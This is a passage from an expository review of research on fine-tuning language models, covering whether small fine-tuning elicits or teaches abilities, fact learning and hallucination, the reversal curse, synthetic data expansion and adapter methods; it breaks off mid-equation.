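Task complexity can provide good evidence that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because every measured length is an upper limit. A shorter program may exist that nobody has found. If a 500-byte program produces good answers, most of the ability was in the model. But when the best program found is several gigabytes long, the researchers may have searched badly, as the SmolLM3 figure suggests.

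EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. In the invented example, the model that already had the ability changed its behaviour after 11 labels. With a much smaller training step, it might need 110 labels, and its EDL would rise from 10 bits to about 99. The result would look much more like teaching, even though the model and the data were the same. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. They developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning, and it would need more work to cover reinforcement learning.

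The choice of examples can matter just as much. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning collections, and accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 percent depending on the collection.

EDL is also an average over the test questions, so it can be small even when training makes a large difference in a rare case. If training saves 10 bits on one question in a thousand, that adds only 0.01 bits to the average. Measuring a rare ability would require a test made up of questions that call for it.

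Neither measure has a natural cut-off between eliciting and teaching. In the multiplication experiment, the earlier lesson made the target task much easier to learn, but a lesson on part of the skill might have made it only somewhat easier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure a continuous trade-off. Researchers usually don't know everything that was in the pretraining data, either. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* says that fine-tuning can teach new skills, but that it is hard to know when skills are entirely new and "often safer to assume the model has seen them". That is a sensible starting assumption for common skills such as school mathematics, but it is less reliable for private documents or events after pretraining, which a model can't have seen.

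## Can small fine-tuning teach new facts?

The usual advice is not to rely on fine-tuning to teach facts. In 2023, OpenAI staff wrote that fine-tuning suits specialized tasks and styles but is "less reliable for factual recall", in a passage Willison quotes. They preferred to put the facts in the prompt, which they compared to letting the model take notes into an exam. Events after pretraining are a good test of whether fine-tuning can teach new facts.

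### Ten tones and 259 articles

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao and colleagues tested both halves of this advice on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using LoRA adapters. For style, they took 1,500 short conversations about subjects such as food and films and had a language model rewrite the chatbot's side in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They trained separate models for each tone, each on 500 to 700 conversations. Models for all ten tones then answered the same new prompts, and another Gemini model tried to match each reply to its tone. It got 96.3 percent right, while random matching would average 10 percent.

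To test whether fine-tuning can teach new facts, researchers fine-tuned Gemini, whose training data ended in November 2023, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. They wrote an exam question for each fact in the articles that nobody could have known before 2024. The fine-tuned models answered 11 percent of the questions correctly.

The two tasks differ in more than whether they teach style or facts. Gemini could presumably already write sarcastically, so fine-tuning only had to get it to use that tone. The articles contained hundreds of separate facts that were new to it, many of them dates and figures. The tone models were also trained and tested on the same kind of conversation, whereas the fact models were trained on Wikipedia articles and tested with exam questions, which have a very different format.

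### What makes a fact hard to teach

To find out which of these differences mattered, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 more models and gave each one six tests, for a total of about 4,000 experiments. The training covered 20, 200 or 4,000 invented facts about real things, fictional things or a character for the model to play, such as a park ranger at Yosemite. The facts came as questions and answers, articles or steps in a piece of reasoning. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text, or several pages, whatever the format. The researchers kept only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt.

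Training on questions and answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. It even beat training on articles at filling in a missing sentence in an article. Training on articles gave low scores on all the tests, especially on direct questions. Every format carried about the same amount of information, so a lack of information doesn't explain the articles' poor results.

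Numbers were harder to learn than categorical facts, such as which fossils occur together. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact figure. One model gave 912 as the number of donors to a campaign when the correct number was 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for the gap, though an exact three-digit number carries more information than a choice among a few categories.

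Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text and the number of passes to match. The subject of the facts made no clear difference. Facts about a character the model was to play were about as hard to learn as facts about a real company or plant.

For the factors that Zhao and colleagues varied, the results support their view that style and facts lie on a single scale. They also show that the failure with Wikipedia articles was partly due to format. The old advice still works fairly well in practice, because a set of company manuals usually contains thousands of facts, many of them numbers, written as articles. The scale also depends on what the model already knows. A tone takes about five bits only if the model can already write in it, so the difference between eliciting and teaching remains.

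### Learning a fact and reaching it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, offer one explanation of why the format matters so much. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw the capitals only as statements, while the other also saw them in four more forms, such as a question and a command. They then taught both copies the capitals of another 1,000 fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y".

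Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 percent of the time for the new countries. When the prompt was instead "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had trained on, the copy with varied training answered correctly 97.7 percent of the time and the other copy never did.

The copy that failed had still learned the capitals. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar wording rose from 0 to 96.3 percent when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the familiar wording produces. Four times as much training on the new capitals did not help, but earlier practice with currencies raised accuracy to 90 percent. The model had to learn how to respond to the unfamiliar wording, and it could learn that from different facts.

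So a wrong answer after fine-tuning may mean that the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it in response to that question. Commercial models were trained on far more kinds of question than Pythia-410M, so this should be less of a problem for them. They may have a different problem with articles, where a fact can appear deep in a long text.

### Commercial fine-tuning services

Most leading commercial models have private weights, so customers have to fine-tune them through the developer's service. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested how well OpenAI's and Google's services could teach facts. They tested new facts with questions about September 2024 news and fictional people. They tested changes to old facts with revised medical guidelines and made-up names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular programming library.

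The model was trained on questions and answers for up to 30 passes. It was then tested on new facts with reworded questions. For changed facts, it had to write a line of code with the new name or answer a question about a patient. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | News | Fictional people | Renamed functions | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 89 | 18 | 54 |
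| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 35 | 6 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 19 | 6 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 |

OpenAI's models averaged 73 percent on reworded questions about the news and 48 percent on reworded questions about the fictional people. They got 91 to 100 percent of the original questions right on both sets, so most of their mistakes came from the change of wording. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but gave 93 when the researchers rephrased the question. The models also tended to repeat a memorized answer where it made no sense. When the researchers moved the date in a news question into the future, OpenAI's models correctly declined to answer only 4 to 10 percent of the time.

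Changed facts were harder to teach, averaging 10 percent for the functions and 40 percent for the guidelines. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model has to replace the old fact everywhere the model uses it. A new guideline may be easier because the model already knows the possible treatments and only has to prefer a different one, whereas it has never seen the new function name.

The Gemini models could hardly repeat even the answers they were trained on. Their low scores pull the averages for all five models down to 37 percent on new facts and 19 percent on changed ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's service changed the models too little to overcome their tendency to decline unfamiliar questions. That seems likely, since Zhao and colleagues did teach facts to models from the same family. Wu and colleagues mostly used each service's default settings, which may also explain why GPT-4o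 mini did so much better than GPT-4o.

### New facts can damage old ones

Learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling those it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Google's PaLM 2. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and this study focused on wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer.

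The researchers first tested what PaLM 2 already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples and collected 170 answers per question, most of them sampled with some randomness. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. Since the training data did not contain the test answers, the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

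PaLM 2 learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. Its test score usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference to the score. After 50 passes, the model had learned all its training examples. The table compares the test scores at these two points for four training sets, each made up of one kind of fact.

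| How PaLM 2 answered the training questions beforehand | Test score at its peak | Test score after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Correctly only in random attempts | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never correctly | 37.5% | 25.8% |

All the scores are fairly low because about 36 percent of the questions were unknown to PaLM 2. The damage is clearer on questions it had always answered correctly. After training on unknown facts alone, it got 95.6 percent of these right at its peak but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data.

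Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted the score well:

test score ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model had learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt performance about as much as learning a known one helped. The effect was weaker but still present for question types that were not in the training set.

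Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0 to 61.8 percent at the early stopping point. But the model answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so it gave about 36 correct answers per hundred questions instead of 43.

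The effect also occurs in models other than PaLM 2 and in tasks other than answering short questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found it in long-form writing and in general instruction data. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the overall share of new facts matters less than whether an entire type of knowledge in the training set is new. The study also found that bringing back a few known facts late in training substantially reduced the effect.

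### Why the damage happens

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a model trained on facts it didn't already know learns to give answers its earlier knowledge doesn't support, and then does the same with other questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence for a different cause: new facts interfere with similar old ones.

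When Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

The researchers then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. The model learned a million facts about coded places just as fully, but its accuracy on real places fell by no more than four points. In a test with 10,000 facts, the loss of accuracy grew steadily as the researchers made the names more realistic.

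This is strong evidence against the idea that the model runs out of room, since both sets contained the same number of facts. It also counts against the bad-habit explanation, because both sets trained the model to give answers it had no basis for. The habit might still play some part if the model had learned to invent answers only for certain kinds of names, since a code would be easy to tell from a real place name.

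Kaplan and colleagues also greatly reduced the damage to old facts. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts. For the rest of training, they penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The drop in performance on old facts shrank from about 15 points to two, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Using a LoRA adapter instead of full fine-tuning did not achieve this at any rank they tried. On ordinary instruction data, where facts are only incidental, the same penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. Standard fine-tuning therefore usually does some damage to old facts, but this damage is not inevitable.

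### How many facts fit in an adapter

Small runs usually involve a LoRA adapter and far fewer than 8,000 new facts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina et al., 2025) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on between one and 3,000 facts that were new to the model. The adapters had rank 1, the smallest possible, and training took ten passes over the data.

The adapters recalled all or nearly all of the facts at every size, including 98 percent of the 3,000. However, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an adapter of a given rank does worse once the material passes a certain amount, and that a higher rank raises that amount.

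Fine-tuning made the model lose correct answers to other questions long before the adapter reached its capacity for new facts. Pletenev and colleagues tested each model on about 21,000 questions, 2,732 of which the original model had always answered correctly. After training on one new fact, the model could no longer answer five of those 2,732 correctly. After ten facts, it had lost 409, or 15 percent. The loss did not grow steadily with the number of facts, and after 100 facts it was 314.

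Training on ten facts probably did so much harm because it repeated the same few answers over and over. One of the ten-fact models began giving the same answers to many unrelated questions. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer appeared 661 times. The harm looks more like a fault of the training method than a limit on how many facts an adapter can take. The researchers used a fairly large training step and did not test whether stopping earlier would have helped.

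The adapters also made the model less likely to respond that it didn't know the answer. The original model declined to answer about 15 percent of the questions. Training on a single new fact cut that to under 4 percent, and after training on ten or more, the model almost never declined. Every training example included an answer, so the model may have learned to always give one.

Mixing in other material helped only partly. With ten rewordings of each fact, the model learned faster and did better on TruthfulQA, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell noticeably. Adding ten known facts for every new one also lowered the MMLU score, and with 3,000 new facts it cut recall to 48 percent. In a smaller set of tests on a Mistral model, accuracy again dropped sharply between one new fact and ten, then recovered a little at 100.

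### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Retrieval avoids the need to teach the model new facts. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, an early comparison by Ovadia and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved recall of facts but did much worse than retrieval.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made a more demanding comparison. They had AI models write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States, each meant to require several pieces of information. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, all trained before 2024. They trained one set of LoRA adapters on the raw descriptions and another on questions and answers. For retrieval, they left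 the model unchanged and gave it the four most relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Trained on raw text | With retrieval | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

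Training on raw text added only four to seven points, consistent with the poor results Zhao and colleagues had with articles. Retrieval more than doubled the scores of the unchanged models.

Training on questions seems to have beaten retrieval, but the comparison favoured training. The training and test questions came from different AI models but covered the same events, so some test questions may have been close to ones used to train the adapter. The trained models had also been trained on this kind of multiple-choice test, while the models with retrieval were given only three examples. Training on the test format may raise scores a lot by itself. On a separate set of science questions, training on questions raised scores from 34–46 percent to 78–87 percent, even though much of that science was probably already covered in pretraining. Yang and colleagues did not train on questions about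 some events and test on others, which would have separated learning the events from learning the test. They also did not try retrieval with a model trained on this kind of test.

Back and colleagues found that models answered questions about long texts better with retrieval than with an adapter trained on the texts. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, Qwen3-8B scored 26.1 percent without the texts, 44.1 percent with an adapter, and 64.5 percent with retrieval. Putting the full text in the prompt raised the score to 72.9 percent, and adding three adapters, each trained on a section of the text, raised it to 76.3 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, combining the full text with adapters did slightly worse than using the full text alone.

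The adapter's main advantage is speed. A model with the full text in its prompt has to process thousands of tokens for every question, and Back and colleagues found that adapters took less time in total over 30 questions about one document. That could make training an adapter worthwhile if many people ask about the same unchanging material.

Retrieval also depends on the documents being right. In *FutureBench* (2026), researchers gave models passages with false answers about events after their training data ended. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini accepted more than 91 percent of these answers, even when the prompt asked them to check the passage. Claude 3.7 accepted fewer when asked to check, but mainly because it declined to answer more often, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6 to 56.0 percent. Fine-tuning on false documents would hardly be safer, and the mistakes would be harder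 to fix, because the model would need more training to replace the false fact, whereas with retrieval someone can correct the document. Wu and colleagues also found that models were worse at learning replacements than at learning new facts.

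## Why can a model recite a new fact but not use it, and does more text help?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on two new facts: its Lisbon office handles all refunds, and Marta Reis runs the Lisbon office. The model may answer questions about either fact correctly and still fail to say who is in charge of refunds. Researchers have found that many models recall trained facts better than they reason with them. Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem seems to be how training stores the facts.

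### The reversal curse

The gap can appear even with a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model could often say who Daphne Barrington was, but not who directed *A Journey Through Time*. They called a model's failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B" the reversal curse.

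They trained the model on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each reworded 30 times. When new questions followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 answered 50 percent correctly for the name-first facts and 96.7 percent for the description-first ones. When the questions reversed that order, it scored 0 and 0.1 percent, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. A larger data set didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders. In that respect, reversal seems harder than the change of wording that Jang and colleagues studied, which a model could learn to handle by training on other facts.

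Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the name comes before the film, so the model is trained to predict the film from the name but not the reverse.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence for this explanation in Google's Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary training left its reverse accuracy near zero, although 40 to 50 percent of the training facts appeared in both orders. They then put a partly blanked-out copy of each sentence before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to predict the name after seeing everything else. Reverse accuracy rose to 45 percent on invented celebrities and 16.7 percent on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the name, reverse accuracy fell back to zero. Even after successful training, the model's internal state for a reversed fact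 stayed far from its state for the original. The method seems to teach the model a second fact rather than a single fact it can use in both directions.

A simpler change to the training text can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which give no information about whom Alice married. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50 percent. The reversal curse is therefore not an absolute limit of models that predict the next token, although this change only partly overcame it.

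Pretraining on huge amounts of text doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order.

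The 2026 experiments used pretrained models with at most about 4 billion parameters, so they can't show how often the largest current models fail. The reversal curse is still a practical concern for small fine-tuning, because a company's documents may state each fact only once. The obvious remedy is to write the training text in both orders, provided the reverse is true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that swapping the two halves of a sentence isn't always valid. "Alice's husband is Bob" supports "Bob's wife is Alice", but "a poodle is a dog" doesn't support "a dog is a poodle".

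### The Knowing-Using Gap

Many useful questions require a model to combine two facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues call the difference between recalling new facts and reasoning with them the Knowing-Using Gap. They measure it as a difference in final accuracy and as the number of extra passes through the training data a model needs before it can use what it has memorized.

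They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models had known about 6 percent of these facts at most. Two kinds of question tested whether they could use the facts:

- In a chaining question, one fact leads to the next. The models learned that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test asked which drug targets the genes that embryos express.
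- In an intersection question, two facts share an answer. The models learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and also carries propiolactone. The test asked which protein carries both.

The models memorized at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the chaining questions. They correctly answered 77 to 98 percent of the intersection questions, but the answer to those is often one the model memorized for either fact alone, so a high score may require little reasoning.

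Dai and colleagues then checked whether the missing knowledge was somewhere inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer updates an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token. Their method, called self-patching, moves one of these states to a different layer:

1. Give the fine-tuned model the two-step question and save its state for the word the question starts from, such as "embryo", at one layer.
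2. Run the same question again and put the saved state in place of the model's own at another layer.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The saved state comes from the same model working on the same question, so self-patching adds no outside information. The table shows the percentage of biomedical chaining questions that each of three of the models answered correctly. For comparison, it also shows the results when the researchers asked the model to reason in writing and when they inserted a state from an unrelated fact.

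| Model | Unchanged | With written reasoning | With an unrelated state | With self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Across all six models and both databases, self-patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. It worked best when it moved states from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that fine-tuning stores new facts outside the middle layers, where the model does most of its combining. Once the model can recite a fact, its loss on that fact is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to a more useful layer.

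The self-patching scores are an upper limit because the researchers used the layers that worked best, and finding those layers requires knowing the right answers. Inserting an unrelated state also raised the scores by about seven points, so some of the gain may come just from disturbing the model. The rest is good evidence that the models had stored facts they couldn't use. But self-patching left about half of these biomedical questions unanswered, and about 70 to 80 percent of the academic ones.

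Written reasoning helped the largest of the three Qwen models most. It gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 70 percent of the gain from self-patching, compared with 15 percent for the smallest, perhaps because a larger model is better at writing down the first answer and using it to find the second. But on intersection questions, written reasoning lowered that model's score from 77.4 to 39.8 percent.

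Dai and colleagues also turned their explanation into a training method. As the model memorizes facts, the method trains its internal state at the halfway layer to be closer to its state three quarters of the way through the layers. Chaining accuracy nearly doubled on two small Qwen models and rose by about 20 percent on two small Llama models, with no loss of memorized facts. The method worked without any two-step questions in the training data, which supports the explanation. But accuracy without the method was so low that the models probably still got most chaining questions wrong with it.

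### Which known facts help a model learn new ones

A model may also be unable to build on facts it learned in pretraining. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) separates "active" facts, which help a model learn something new, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall.

The researchers built each new set of facts on one the model had already learned. For example, it had learned which continent many places are in, so they assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on sentences about an invented novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. The sentences did not mention continents. Then they asked the model about places that were not in the fine-tuning data. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must have used the fact, learned before fine-tuning, that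 Munich is in Europe.

Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal state. They took the state for a place name such as "Paris", compressed it to 16 numbers, z, and trained a classifier to choose the continent:

probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)

The classifier multiplies the 16 numbers by learned weights W and adds constants b to get a score for each continent, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Everything before the softmax is linear, so the classifier works well only if the state already separates the continents clearly. The researchers tested it on places it hadn't trained on, then subtracted the test score that always guessing the most common answer would get. They call the difference pre-linearity.

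They repeated this for 70 kinds of fact, such as the location of a company's headquarters, in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, pre-linearity had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the new facts, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for how well the model recalled the old facts. The correlation for pre-linearity was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in pretraining text.

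The models' mistakes also tended to match the classifier's. If the classifier tended to place a European city in Asia, the fine-tuned model tended to give that city a zebra. The classifier's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5 percent of the fine-tuned model's mistakes, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the mistakes. The original model's three most likely answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

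A trainer could use this test to predict which patterns a model will extend to new cases. Suppose delivery rules depend on a town's region, and the classifier can easily read the region from the model's state. The model should apply the rules to many towns not in its training data. If the rules depend on population instead, and the classifier can't read population from the model's state, the model may have to learn the rules town by town, even if it can state each town's population when asked.

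The evidence is a correlation, however strong, because Mehri and Schütze did not make a set of facts easier to read and then check whether the model learned more from it. They also studied facts from pretraining, so their results don't show whether facts taught by fine-tuning can become active.

### Expanding a small collection of text

Pretraining text states a common fact in many ways, while a small collection may state it only once. A trainer can try to make up for this by rewriting the collection, for example by shortening it. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *Learning Beyond the Surface*, found that training LoRA adapters on medical and financial documents helped Llama models only slightly. When they trained on the documents reduced to subject-relation-object facts, the models recalled 97 to 99 percent of the facts tested.

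The test questions used the same form as these bare facts, so the high scores show only that the models had memorized them. Questions with several correct answers were harder. With ten guesses, the 8-billion-parameter model found 82 percent of the answers in medicine and 50 percent in finance. Bare facts are easy to memorize, but they give a model little practice in combining them.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did the opposite and made the text much longer. Their method, EntiGraph, has another language model write about the connections within each document:

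1. The writing model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists its main people, places, ideas and other entities.
2. For each pair of entities, and each group of three, it rereads the document and writes a passage about how they are related.
3. The trainer collects all the passages and uses them for continued pretraining, with some general text mixed in.

The number of passages grows quickly. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

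The source was 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, the reading test that Back and colleagues also used. They total 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest collection in the large domain runs that Yang, Band and colleagues list for comparison. EntiGraph expanded them to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many. On average, an article of about 5,000 tokens became about 1.7 million. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes. By the rule of six, that would take about 30 hours on one H100 and cost about $90 at the price used earlier, not counting the general text or the cost of having GPT-4 Turbo write the passages.

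Without access to the articles, the original model answered 39.5 percent of 4,609 multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would score 25 percent. After training on the EntiGraph text, it answered 56.2 percent correctly. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of new tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points but required as much additional text as had been used up to then.

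Training repeatedly on the original articles gave a lower score than no training at all, consistent with other researchers' poor results with raw Wikipedia articles. Paraphrases helped, but much less than EntiGraph passages. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) revisits this experiment and also reports that the benefit of additional paraphrases falls quickly. However, the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, so they did not compare the two methods at full size.

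Retrieval still did better than EntiGraph training, raising the original Llama model's score to 60.4 percent. The gain from training was about 80 percent as large. Using both raised the score to 62.6 percent. For someone who can keep the documents available, the extra two points may not justify writing and training on 455 million tokens.

### Does the new text add information?

If the writing model makes no mistakes, every passage follows from the source, so the new text adds no information beyond it. Yang, Band and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges the knowledge into a form that is easier to learn. Suppose an article connects A with B in one place and B with C in another. A model that only memorizes will learn those two connections. EntiGraph also writes a passage connecting A with C, so the model can memorize that connection too. This works out, before training, the kind of chain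 that the models in Dai and colleagues' study couldn't follow by themselves.

The researchers describe this process with a simplified mathematical model. It treats the source as a network of entities and assumes that the language model knows only the connections it has read. After t new passages, the share of all possible connections that it knows is approximately

known share ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

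p is the share of connections stated in the source, and C is the further share that someone could work out from them. The formula groups connections by how often they appear in new passages. For group k, μ(k) is the group's share of the connections, and aₖ is the chance that a new passage covers a given connection in the group. The sum Σ adds up the connections that are still missing. Common connections appear before rare ones, so the known share grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off at p + C as the sum shrinks to zero.

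The limit depends on how densely the source connects its entities. In the simplest version, with a very large number of entities and an average of λ stated connections leading from each, it is

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ−1))

With 1.5 connections per entity, someone could eventually work out about 34 percent of all possible connections. The figure rises to 63 percent with two connections per entity and 88 percent with three. However much text the writing model produces, it can add only facts that follow from the source, facts it learned in its own training, and fabrications. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens, but it is flexible enough that it could fit many smooth curves.

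A real writing model brings its own knowledge and mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the model it helped to train, so some of the gain could have come from GPT-4 Turbo's abilities. To test this, the researchers replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model about the same size as the trained one, and generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy rose at the same rate with each doubling of the generated text but stayed at a lower level. The matching rate is good evidence that the trained model was learning about the articles and not just copying a stronger model, while the lower level suggests that the quality of the writing model still matters.

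The researchers also checked 150 of GPT-4 Turbo's sentences by hand. About half were subjective, and almost all the others were accurate. The researchers expect more errors with harder material, such as research papers. That is a drawback where expansion would be most valuable, because a general model may misunderstand a company's specialized documents.

Later work applies the idea to pretraining. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a model on the relations between documents in the pretraining collection, then use it to generate a vast amount of new text. They train the main model on both the original documents and the new ones. Because the model that generates the new text learns from the same collection, the method should reduce the need for a stronger outside model. It uses connections between documents, whereas EntiGraph uses connections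 within a single document.

### Adapters written by another network

Researchers can change how the facts get into the weights instead of rewriting the text. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, July 2026) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read facts and produce the weights of a LoRA adapter, while the language model stayed frozen. The training set had 1.25 million questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each question required one to four steps. For each question, the hypernetwork received four facts, only one of which was relevant.

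The researchers compared this method with ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (up to 7 billion for full fine-tuning). Loss followed a power law,

loss = a × Tᵇ

where T is the number of parameters in the language model and a and b are constants for each method and test. If b is −0.107, for example, a model ten times as large has 22 percent less loss, because 10^(−0.107) is about 0.78. The table converts their results in this way.

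| Test | Hypernetwork | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | 41% less loss | 44% | 44% |
| New subjects | 35% | 29% | 34% |
| New subjects, reworded | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| New subjects, multiple choice | 33% | 24% | 21% |

Larger models therefore benefited more from the hypernetwork than from the other two methods when the questions were unfamiliar. These figures show how fast each method improves with model size, not which method has the lowest loss at a given size. Each figure comes from only four or five models.

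It is less clear how much any of the methods taught the models. The training set did not include the facts behind the test questions on familiar subjects, and the other tests covered subjects that the researchers had held out. LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore only have taught the models how to answer such questions, and the facts themselves would have had to come from pretraining. The hypernetwork may have had an advantage. Dhankhar and colleagues write that no method had access to the collection of facts during testing, but they also describe the adapter as "conditioned on the injected facts at inference time". If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact as input before each answer, it was working more like retrieval.

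Size is another drawback. The largest hypernetworks had about 2.5 billion parameters, while the language model they served had 1.5 billion. Scaling up the language model also reduced the loss more than scaling up the hypernetwork.

### Training the least used directions

Minor Component Adaptation, or MiCA, keeps the usual form of a LoRA adapter but restricts what training can change. Rüdiger and Raschka (2026), in *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, start by breaking each weight matrix into three parts:

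W = UΣVᵀ

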